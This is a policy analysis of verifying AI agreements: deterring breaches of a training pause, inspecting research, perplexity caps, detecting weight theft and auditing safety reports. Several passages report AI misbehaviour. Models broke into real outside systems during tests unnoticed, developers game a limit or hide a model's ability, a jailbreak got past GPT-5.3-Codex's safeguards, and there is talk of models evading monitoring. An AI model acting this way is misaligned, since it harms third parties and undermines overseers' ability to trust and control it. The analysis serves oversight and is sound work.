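Whether this is high enough depends on how a country values three outcomes. C is the value of cooperation, with both countries keeping the pause. T is the value of a secret advance that the rival doesn't answer in time. R is the value of an open race, which is also what a violator ends up with if its rival finds out in time. A country has no reason to breach when

C ≥ pR + (1 − p)T

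Substituting the expression for p and rearranging gives the monitoring needed for deterrence:

m ≥ ln((T − R)/(C − R)) / w

In Gan's example, T is 3.2, R is 1.0, C is 2.5 and the window is 12 months. Then (T − R)/(C − R) is 2.2/1.5, and its natural logarithm is 0.383. Dividing by 12 gives 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. The chance of a finding within the window is about 32 percent.

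Becker's formula gives the same answer. A successful breach is worth 0.7 more than keeping the pause (3.2 minus 2.5), and discovery lowers the violator's payoff by 2.2 (3.2 minus 1.0). A breach stops being worthwhile when p reaches 0.7 divided by 2.2, or about 32 percent.

The response in this model is restorative in Iklé's sense, because it only puts the violator in the race it would have faced without an agreement. If a punishment left the violator with a value of 0 instead of 1.0, the required detection probability would fall to 22 percent.

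### Deterring a breach and being sure of catching it

In this example, a 32 percent chance of detection is enough to remove a country's incentive to breach the pause. But it gives the other country little protection if its rival breaches anyway, because the breach would succeed 68 percent of the time.

A 32 percent chance of detection can be enough to deter a breach and may still be too low for a country to trust its security to the agreement. It deters a government that knows the odds and values the outcomes as Gan assumes, but a country relying on the agreement also has to consider that it may have misjudged its rival. If the rival values a successful breach at 4.0 instead of 3.2, deterring it would take a detection probability of 50 percent. With monitoring set for 32 percent, the rival would breach and probably go undetected.

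Assurance requires much more monitoring than deterrence. Under Gan's formula, keeping the chance of a successful breach below some level β requires m to be at least ln(1/β)/w. For β of 10 percent and a 12-month window, that is 0.19 findings a month, six times what deterrence requires.

The two countries in the example wouldn't accept that much monitoring. Each gains 1.5 more from cooperating than from racing, and monitoring costs each of them 27 times m, the number of findings a month. Neither will therefore accept more than 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, the detection probability is 49 percent at the start of the pause. The cost of monitoring would have to fall by about 71 percent for them to accept enough to reach 90 percent.

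Under Paul Nitze's test, a government must be assured that it would detect a violation early enough to deny the violator any benefit. A pause that only just deters cheating in Gan's model would fall far short of this. A government that insists on Nitze's test may therefore reject agreements that its rival would have kept, but if it accepts deterrence instead, it is relying on its estimate of the rival's motives.

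### Why the response window shrinks

A pause becomes harder to police the longer it lasts, even if both countries comply. In the model, both continue to install chips during the pause, and their computing capacity doubles every six months. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing used for research only doubles the pace of research, so the pace each country could reach doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating in month 24 can do research four times as fast as it could have on the first day, while the leader's paused models are no further ahead.

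At first, the follower makes most of its progress by picking up the leader's methods, which Gan calls diffusion. More chips don't speed up diffusion, so the window doesn't shrink fourfold. The table gives Gan's figures for the window and the monitoring needed, and the detection probability if the countries never increased their monitoring.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | p if monitoring stays at its first level |
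|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 32% |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 28% |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 24% |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 20% |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 17% |

At 18.9 months into the pause, the window falls to 6.9 months, and the monitoring needed to deter a breach rises above 0.056 findings a month, the most that either country will accept. Better monitoring could still deter a breach after that, but each country would rather race than accept it.

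If the cost of monitoring is halved, cooperation holds until month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause. A new breach at that point couldn't succeed before the leader restarted on schedule. If the cost doubles instead, the agreement can't begin.

Slow decisions also shorten the period in which cooperation holds. Cooperation lasts only until month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart after a finding, and until month 10.9 if it needs two. A government that spent two months debating the evidence would shorten cooperation as much as if computing capacity doubled every three months instead of every six. The United States accused Russia publicly over its banned missile about a year after raising it with Moscow, and a delay that long would be far too long here.

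Gan suggests that the agreement would last longer if both countries also committed to doing the same safety research and let inspectors verify it. This makes cooperation safer and so more valuable, and in the example it extends the pause to month 25.5. Freezing the two countries' stocks of chips might extend it further. The window shrinks in these equations only because research capacity grows, so a verified halt to new chips would stop it shrinking. A freeze would be costly, but tracking new chips is one of the easier parts of enforcement.

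### How far to trust the numbers

Gan chose the payoffs to illustrate the argument and didn't estimate them from evidence. They come from assumptions such as a catastrophe risk of 10 percent if both countries pause and 40 percent if both race. Nobody knows how much either government would value a lead in AI, so month 18.9 is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last.

Gan's own checks change the date substantially. In the paper's main simulation, a 36-month pause carries a 2.3 percent risk of catastrophe and a race carries an 80 percent risk. When these risks replace the chosen ones, the leader would at first rather stay paused than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart isn't believable and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes believable after about six months of safety research, and cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. In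 a milder scenario where a race carries a 28 percent risk, the threat is believable from the start, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

The result also depends on having a clear leader. If the follower were six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring, more than the countries would pay for at the standard cost. If the two countries were exactly equal, a breach would put the violator ahead at once, and the other would have time to respond only if a small lead weren't decisive. Gan finds that an agreement between equals could last about a year if a breach needed the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress to become decisive, but could never start if six months were enough.

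I question Gan's definition of a successful breach more than any single number. A breach counts as successful once the follower overtakes the paused leader. But in the main simulation, a leader that ignored the breach and restarted on schedule would still be first to build AI that outperforms the best human experts, in month 39.6. The breach matters only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example if it gave the follower a military advantage.

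Several simplifications make monitoring look better than it would be. Every finding in the model is true and both sides accept it, whereas real inspectors face false alarms and denials. The model includes the resources spent on monitoring but not the military secrets that inspectors might learn, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. On the other hand, Gan considers only one round of decisions, and countries that expect to renew an agreement many times have more to lose by breaking it.

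The central mechanism held in most cases when Gan varied the follower's computing, the size of a decisive lead and each side's stake in a race. Whenever there was a window at the start, it was shorter after two years.

The rate of findings may be the weakest point of all. An average wait of 31 months may be optimistic, since the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for well over a decade. If a finding took ten years on average, p over a 12-month window would be just under 10 percent. One programme is a poor basis for estimating a rate, and a monitored pause would have inspectors, which the Biological Weapons Convention lacked. Still, anyone relying on the 32 percent figure should be able to say where the findings would come from.

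### What can inspectors see of AI research?

A pause on large training runs still lets developers improve their methods, so some proposed agreements would restrict research too. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 ways to check whether developers are following such restrictions, without taking a position on which research governments should ban.

Small experiments are almost impossible to detect. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two leading language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that developers needed less than the computing capacity of eight H100 chips to produce about half of those innovations. Most people own less than that, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

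But many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large model, so researchers who want to advance the best models eventually need more chips. That makes the later stages of secret research easier to detect. Monitors would also have relatively few people to watch. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers, or perhaps only thousands, have the relevant skills.

The table sorts the main kinds of evidence in Scher's catalogue.

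| What inspectors examine | What it could reveal | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Code and experiment logs at declared laboratories | Work on banned methods | A laboratory may not show them everything |
| Training runs on monitored chips | Use of a method that nobody has declared | Runs on hidden chips |
| Text going into and out of models on monitored chips | An AI model doing banned research | Users can disguise the work or move it to a few hidden chips |
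| Finished models | An unexplained jump in ability | A secret model never reaches the inspectors |
| Researchers and officials | The existence of a secret project | Somebody has to talk |

Checking training runs for new methods seems especially useful. A secret team might invent a method on eight hidden chips, but it would want a large cluster to exploit it, and governments are likely to be monitoring the largest clusters. Inspectors could miss the research and still catch the developer when it tried to use the result. An automated reviewer could read the code and report only signs of a violation, so inspectors wouldn't see the developer's other secrets. They would still need proof that the review covered every run and that nobody had tricked the reviewer.

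Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to work best for detecting fully secret projects. Surprise inspections could help, but governments are reluctant to use them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded one.

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and expects it to get worse as AI models take over more research. Today a hidden project needs skilled people as well as chips, and those people can resign, boast about the project or report it. Once models can do the research by themselves, a hidden project will need only chips, so there will be no human researchers to reveal it. However, governments could monitor the models closely without raising the legal and moral objections that monitoring people would.

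A research ban could still greatly reduce the amount of research even if few violators were caught. Scher informally guesses that making this research a crime would cut the total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, because most companies and scientists obey the law and investors would leave. The guess is speculative, and even if it is right, the remaining researchers would be the most determined ones, and some might work for a government. Scher doesn't estimate how likely any of the 28 methods is to detect them, so the catalogue doesn't give a value for m.

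### Would a limit on capability be easier to check?

A different approach is to limit how capable models may become instead of watching everything developers do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed such limits for the whole industry in November 2026 (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026). Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they could better understand and monitor their models.

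Pachocki suggests perplexity as the yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is, on average, equal to that of a choice among ten equally likely options. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss.

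Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits that could loosen as safety methods improve. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that crossed it.

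An inspector could check a score much more easily than a company's confidence in its safeguards. An outside body could run each developer's pretrained model on the same private collection of text and compare the result with the limit. The developer would give up some secrecy. Pachocki, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's scores gives competitors a clearer picture of its position.

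Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own pretraining losses, but argued that a limit based on loss alone has three drawbacks. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, gives the details.

Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns later through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, compared with o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

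The measure is also easy to game. Kaplan argues that a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. And because the limit would not cover reinforcement learning, companies would put more effort into it. Kaplan thinks this could make models more likely to act against human intentions, and cites evidence that flawed training environments contributed to recent incidents. He would also track how capable finished models are, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

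Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how a developer could game a perplexity limit. The developer could build a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It would treat any text containing a Z as impossible, so its perplexity on that text would be infinite and it would pass any limit. An auditor would spot that trick immediately, but subtler ones, such as changing how the model splits text into pieces, could be hard to tell from ordinary engineering. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to see whether the developer had hidden some of its ability.

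Gaming also makes it unclear what inspectors are supposed to detect. Unless the agreement defines and bans gaming, a developer that worsens its model's score without weakening the model still complies with the agreement as worded. Inspectors who discovered this would only have found a flaw in the rule.

A perfectly enforced cap on perplexity would still allow a good deal of progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared models whose weights anyone can download and found that, among those with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast over time as it did among the best models overall (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). If the same holds for the leading private models, the cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it holds for them, particularly once companies have no other way to improve.

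Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal if a competent third party judges compliance, because they expect auditors to notice the worst gaming and tighten the standard over time. They worry more that companies under a perplexity limit would accumulate better training methods without using them in their largest models. A company that later broke the limit could apply them all at once and nearly catch up to where it would have been without the limit. The longer the limit had held, the less time others would have to respond, as with the chips that accumulate in Gan's model.

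## Would anyone notice if model weights were poorly protected or stolen?

A developer can fall short of its promised security for years without having its weights stolen, and a skilled thief can copy weights even when the developer has kept every promise. A shortfall and a theft leave different evidence. Employees and auditors can detect a shortfall by checking who has access to the weights and whether the promised safeguards are running, but outsiders usually can't. SB 53 lets developers redact security details from their published frameworks, and outside reviewers give developers low scores for their disclosures about weight security.

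A theft of model weights may never be discovered, because the developer still has its own copy and its products keep working. The thief has to stay hidden only while getting in, copying the weights and getting out, and can then run the model on private computers.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual standard for weight security comes from the American research organisation RAND. For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribing employees. It sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, then defined the security level (SL) needed to stop each class.

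| Level | Attackers a developer should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and malicious insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

Even the top security level doesn't guarantee protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt at detailed requirements for that level, describes security that "could plausibly thwart" the strongest attackers.

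Painter (2025) writes in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that RAND's scale has strongly influenced developers' safety frameworks. Painter is policy director at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and advises companies on these frameworks. A framework might, for example, require a developer to protect a model's weights from states if the model could automate AI research. Originally, a developer without the required security was meant to stop building more capable models until it met the requirement, so admitting a shortfall could also trigger a pause.

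Developers mostly judge for themselves whether they have reached a given security level. Anthropic, for example, said in May 2025 that it had put in place safeguards aimed at non-state attackers such as criminal groups, and that the most sophisticated attackers were out of scope, but readers have no way to test that statement.

Falling short on security can save a developer a lot of money and time. Painter says companies with about 30 employees worry that they might have to halt their research and move the whole team onto security. Every developer has a commercial reason to keep its weights from competitors, but Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, argues that market forces alone won't solve the problem. If someone uses a stolen model to attack a hospital, the developer bears only part of the harm, so it has a reason to spend less on security than the public would want.

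### How long do intruders stay hidden?

No public statistics cover thefts of model weights, so the best available evidence comes from break-ins at companies of all kinds. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, carried out in 2025. Intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days overall and 122 days in espionage cases.

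Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 percent of Mandiant's investigations, up from 43 percent the year before. In another 34 percent, an outside organisation told them, according to Briefly's *M-Trends 2026*. Most of the remaining victims presumably heard from the attackers, who must make contact to get a ransom. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that intruders had been inside for a median of nine days when victims found them and 25 days when an outsider alerted the victim.

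Someone stealing weights to use them in secret would behave more like a spy than a ransom gang, so the 122-day figure is more relevant. If the chance of discovery were the same every day, a median of 122 days would give a company about an 8 percent chance of noticing the theft within two weeks and 16 percent within a month.

RAND expects the weights of leading models to take up terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to spot. A 2-terabyte file takes about four and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the transfer takes more than 18 days. The developer would still have only a 10 percent chance of noticing the intruder in that time if it discovered espionage at the average rate. A developer that watches its weights closely should do better than the average company, especially since a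 long, steady transfer is suspicious.

All these figures leave out the intrusions that nobody found. Suppose spies break into 100 companies and 40 eventually notice, half of them within 122 days. The published median would be 122 days, but the chance of detection within 122 days would be only 20 percent. The share of intrusions that goes unnoticed is unknown. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

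A company that finds an intruder may still not know what the intruder took. Kutscher describes spies who stayed inside networks for nearly 400 days, while companies commonly keep activity logs for only 90. By the time a company with 90 days of logs investigates such an intrusion, it has deleted the records of the break-in and most of what followed.

Anthropic failed to notice when its own models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests, even though it had records of the tests. A company investigating a theft of model weights would have no such record of what the thief did. According to GovTech, the affected organisations didn't notice the intrusions at the time either. Anthropic reported three incidents in July 2026 after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, which it did after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world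 systems during testing* (2026).

### Known incidents at AI developers

The table lists some known cases, including one in which weights escaped.

| Incident | What the intruder obtained | Who noticed | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2023 | Weights of the LLaMA model | People who saw the copy online | The copy was online |
| OpenAI, early 2023 | Employees' messages about its technology | OpenAI, by April 2023 | The New York Times, July 2024 |
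| Anthropic, April 2026 | Use of Claude Mythos, a restricted model | Unclear | Bloomberg, the same month |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Business records and internal messages | Anthropic, at least in part | The Washington Post, October 2026 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Possibly conversations in a meeting room | OpenAI, within days | A criminal case, 13 October 2026 |

According to RAND, the known cases in which a developer permanently lost control of one of the most capable models of its time are the Meta leak and, arguably, a 2024 leak of a model from the French developer Mistral. Both leaks became known because copies appeared online, but a thief who wanted a model for private use would have no reason to post it.

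The New York Times reported that a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took details from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, because it believed that the hacker was a private individual and had taken no customer data. Outsiders could not question that judgement for about 15 months.

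Members of a private online chat group gained access to Claude Mythos without permission on the day Anthropic announced the model, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Bloomberg's account in Fortune (2026). Bloomberg's source said the group had used the model regularly since then, though not for hacking, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). Using a model on its developer's computers is less serious than having its weights, because the developer can cut off access.

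Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of the US government's DOGE cost-cutting project, tested Anthropic's defences in 2026 under a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws. Its AI agents got in through another company's business software in less than 12 hours. They reached salary details, meeting records and messages about advanced models, but no weights or model code, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Anthropic told the Washington Post that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day (quoted in Tangermann (2026), *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*).

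Both companies had an interest in how the story sounded, since Cathedral sells security tools and Anthropic has a reputation to protect. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of failing to disclose everything it had done inside the systems. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Post and thought that the problem was significant and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software suppliers better.

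OpenAI found a hidden recording device in a conference room on 30 September 2026 and concluded that an employee had planted it a few days earlier. The FBI arrested an engineer on 9 October, and the public learned of the case four days later, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The criminal complaint contains no explanation of what the engineer might have wanted to do with any recordings. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights. This doesn't prove that nobody took them, though OpenAI had good reason to investigate thoroughly.

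A recorded conversation can be valuable even if no weights are stolen. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation can reveal some of the methods that make models better. This theft would also be hard to detect afterwards, although someone could find the recording device.

None of the four cases at OpenAI and Anthropic is known to have exposed weights. Developers may protect weights much better than they protect messages and payroll records. But the public record would look the same if other intruders had copied weights and nobody had noticed.

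### Why penalties after a theft come too late

A thief avoids the cost of training, which reportedly came to $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, according to RAND. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). A thief can also retrain the stolen model to answer requests it used to refuse.

A court can fine the developer and imprison the thief, but it can't confirm that every copy of the weights is gone. Finding the theft early still helps, because the developer can block the route the thief used before it trains its next model, and governments can prepare for attacks that use the stolen one.

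Penalties imposed only after a theft is discovered also do little to deter poor security. Suppose a developer could save $30 million a year by skipping promised safeguards, at the risk of a 10 percent chance of theft each year. If investigators have a 40 percent chance of discovering a theft and tracing it to the missing safeguards, the developer has only a 4 percent chance of being caught each year. Even a $600 million penalty would then cost it an average of $24 million a year, which is less than it saves, leaving aside its own losses from the theft.

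Adding a yearly audit with a 50 percent chance of finding that the safeguards are missing raises the chance of being caught to 52 percent, so a penalty of $58 million is enough to deter the breach. The audit also gives the developer a chance to fix the problem before anyone steals the weights. In Polinsky and Shavell's example of the substandard chemical tank, an inspector can likewise penalise the owner before the tank ruptures.

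Punishing only thefts might also discourage developers from looking for them. The reporting duties in California and the EU don't solve this, because a developer can report only a theft it has discovered.

### What can a security test establish?

An auditor can confirm that a promised safeguard exists and is switched on. Testing whether it would stop an attacker is harder and usually requires hiring people to try to break in. Such a test can reveal weaknesses but can't rule them out, because a real attacker may be more skilled or try a different route.

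Cathedral's test shows how much the result depends on what the testers may attack. According to Anthropic, Cathedral first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. A test limited to that software would have given Anthropic a good result. RAND likewise warns that strong protection against one category of attack doesn't protect a company from the others.

Security tests show more about whether criminals could steal model weights than about whether states could. RAND's experts largely agreed on what the three weaker classes of attacker can do, but disagreed much more about the two strongest. They rated eight of the 38 attack methods as probably out of reach for the weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the stronger ones. A developer could therefore pass a thorough SL3 test and still be open to attacks that its testers couldn't have carried out. Checking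 whether a developer meets SL4 or SL5 would probably require help from intelligence agencies, which know more than private auditors about how states break in.

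## Can outsiders tell whether a developer reported its safety tests fully and truthfully?

Anyone can notice that a developer has released a model without the safety report it promised, so the probability of detection is close to 100 percent within days of the release. It is much harder to notice that a published report leaves out a bad result, describes a weak test or contains a false number, because such a report can look exactly like a good one. Nobody knows the probability of detecting a misleading report, and it could be very low.

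Developers usually publish safety test results in a system card or model card, which also describes a new model's abilities and safeguards. The table lists what can be wrong with these documents.

| Problem | What readers see | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The report is missing | A new model with no report | Looking for it |
| The developer left out some results | Good results on the tests it chose to publish | A full list of the tests it ran |
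| The developer ran a test weakly | A low score for a dangerous ability | Running the test again with more effort |
| The developer published a false result | A plausible number | The model's raw answers, or a repeat of the test on the same version |

### Misleading readers without a false number

Suppose a developer promises not to release any model that lies more than 50 percent of the time on an honesty test, and its new model's true rate is 51 percent. If each run of the test uses 1,000 fresh questions, the model will score below 50 percent about a quarter of the time by chance. A developer that ran the test five times and published only the lowest score would have a 77 percent chance of appearing to comply without falsifying any results.

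Test results can also be incomplete for innocent reasons. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company's new coding model scored 90 percent on CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can find and exploit real flaws in web applications. Technical problems prevented OpenAI from running six of the 40 challenges. The score would have been about 77 percent if the model had failed all six and about 92 percent if it had solved them all. Readers can work out that range only because OpenAI disclosed that it had not run those challenges.

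### Why a weak test understates a model's abilities

A model that breaks into a practice network clearly has that ability, but a failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because the testers may have given it too few attempts, poor tools or too little time. For example, a model with a 5 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 46 percent chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts. OpenAI scored GPT-5.3-Codex over 12 attempts on professional-level hacking puzzles. A developer that allowed only one attempt could report a far lower score for the same model.

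The number of attempts also affects how effective safeguards appear. Before GPT-5.3-Codex was released, the UK's AI Security Institute tested it and took about ten hours to develop a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. The jailbreak worked on 77.8 percent of a set of forbidden hacking requests when each request was tried up to 200 times. A single attempt could have succeeded as little as 0.75 percent of the time on average, so a test with one attempt per request might have made the safeguards look more than 99 percent effective.

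Test results also depend on how long the test runs. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another government body with early access, found that the model was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours, which a one-hour test would have missed.

Refusals can also hide a model's abilities. GPT-5.2-Thinking, an earlier OpenAI model, declined or only partly answered 30 percent of the questions in one biology test, which made it look less capable than it was. Suppose a model refuses 30 percent of the questions on a test and gets 80 percent of the rest right. It will score 56 percent if refusals count as failures and 86 percent if they count as successes, so a reader can't interpret the score without knowing the scoring rule. OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it decides internally whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, which is the cautious choice.

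OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. The framework acknowledges that a one-time test gives a lower bound on what a model can do. Yet developers often use tests to rule out a danger, and a weak test makes the danger easier to rule out.

Developers also have a reason to want low scores, because a high one can require costly safeguards or a delay. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety framework, has described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under that pressure.

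### What an outsider would need

To check a reported result, an outsider would first need access to the model version the developer tested, preferably with its safeguards switched off. The public product may not be a good substitute. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex block some hacking requests and send others to a less capable model, so a researcher who repeated a hacking test through the public product could measure the safeguards or a different model.

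The outsider would also need the test settings, including the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts, the time limit and the scoring rule. Without them, a different score might only mean that the two tests differed.

Raw outputs, the full record of what the model wrote and did, would show whether it failed a task, refused it or ran into a software fault. They would also let outsiders check the grading when a developer has used a model to do it, as OpenAI did when it had another of its models grade attempts to break GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards.

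Publishing everything would create other problems. OpenAI developed one set of biology questions with a company called Gryphon Scientific and has kept it private. If the questions were public, future models could learn the answers during training, and the test would stop measuring ability. OpenAI also withheld parts of its internal report on the safeguards because they could help attackers.

A developer can get around this by giving trusted testers private access, as OpenAI did with the British and American government bodies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits OpenAI with strong external testing and comparatively broad risk assessment. But testing a model independently is different from auditing the developer's own results. A government tester may find a danger that the developer missed and still not learn whether the developer left one of its own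 tests out of its report.

### When a report is late or incomplete

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish its first model card until 16 April. Journalists noticed the missing card less than two weeks after the release. In the White House commitments, Google had promised a report on each significant new model, but with no deadline. Google replied that the March version was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available.

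People were already using the model in March, but the model card was early by Google's definition of a release, because general availability came only in June. A developer that decides when a model counts as released can also decide when its report is due. The commitment was voluntary, so nobody could fine Google for the delay. SB 53 has since set a deadline for large developers' reports.

A developer can also publish a report on time but leave out a section. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers four categories of risk: hacking, weapons such as pathogens, harmful manipulation, and loss of control (models that evade human oversight or that people can't reliably shut down). It defines three risk tiers for each category except harmful manipulation, for which OpenAI was still working out an approach. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the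 full version in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but published no risk tiers for any of them.

On 14 September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, had publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with these omissions. The report came about three months after the first release, although anyone could have spotted that release's omission the day it came out. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law and pointed to its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

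OpenAI had published ratings under that older framework. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, treated the three GPT-5.6 models as High for hacking and for biological and chemical risk, but below High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for hacking. The two frameworks describe the most serious hacking abilities in similar words, so a reader can guess which tier would apply. Loss of control as a whole has no comparable rating, an omission that the Midas Project emphasised.

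Whether the omission was a breach depends on what OpenAI promised. OpenAI wrote that it would estimate risks using the tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that it would publish details of its assessments in system cards "or in other reporting". It also described most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately and decided that its promise didn't require it to publish them. It may have concluded that the tiers weren't practicable for these models, or it may have skipped the assessment. Outsiders can easily see that the tiers are missing, but they can't tell which of these explanations is correct.

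### When a published score breaks the rule

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a fuller version of its safety policy in August 2025. According to Gallagher, who writes about the Midas Project's findings, the policy ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a score of 71.9 percent.

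Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog AI Lab Watch, noticed the conflict in xAI's own documents and accused the company of violating its policy and "trying to do so quietly". The Information reported the conflict about a month after the release, in the week that Governor Newsom signed SB 53.

xAI's answer was that the threshold didn't apply to a model meant for coding. There is something to this, since a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs in conversation may reveal little about the quality of its code. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control may be greater for coding models, because they often act with less human supervision. If xAI meant to exempt coding models, it could have written the exemption into the policy a week earlier.

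Of the five disclosure cases, this is the clearest apparent breach, because the policy set a numerical limit and xAI's own result exceeded it. It had no legal consequence under SB 53 because the law had not yet taken effect.

xAI's later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 percent, just inside the limit. The model may really have been more honest, or xAI may have run the test differently or more often. Nobody has shown that xAI manipulated the score, but the score alone can't rule it out. On a test of 1,000 questions, the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way, so even an honest 49 percent would be weak evidence that the true rate was below 50.

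### When the dispute is about what the promise means

On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. It scored 84.6 percent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, as quoted by Gallagher, Google promised new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

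When The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model still applied. After a further question, Google said it had also run more safety evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project took this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

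The timing is suggestive but doesn't prove which model Google used. Some of the jump in the score could have come from running an existing model with more computation. Google's first answer is weaker than it sounds, because the promise as quoted depends on how much performance improves, and more computation can greatly improve an old model's performance. Its second answer is stronger, because if Google ran the extra evaluations, it may have kept a promise to evaluate, even though it didn't publish the results when the Midas Project asked. Outsiders would need the results and dates of those evaluations to settle the matter.

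The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about a different condition. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against misalignment when the company makes large-scale internal use of a model it rates High for hacking. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, for example by deceiving its users or sabotaging research. GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High for hacking.

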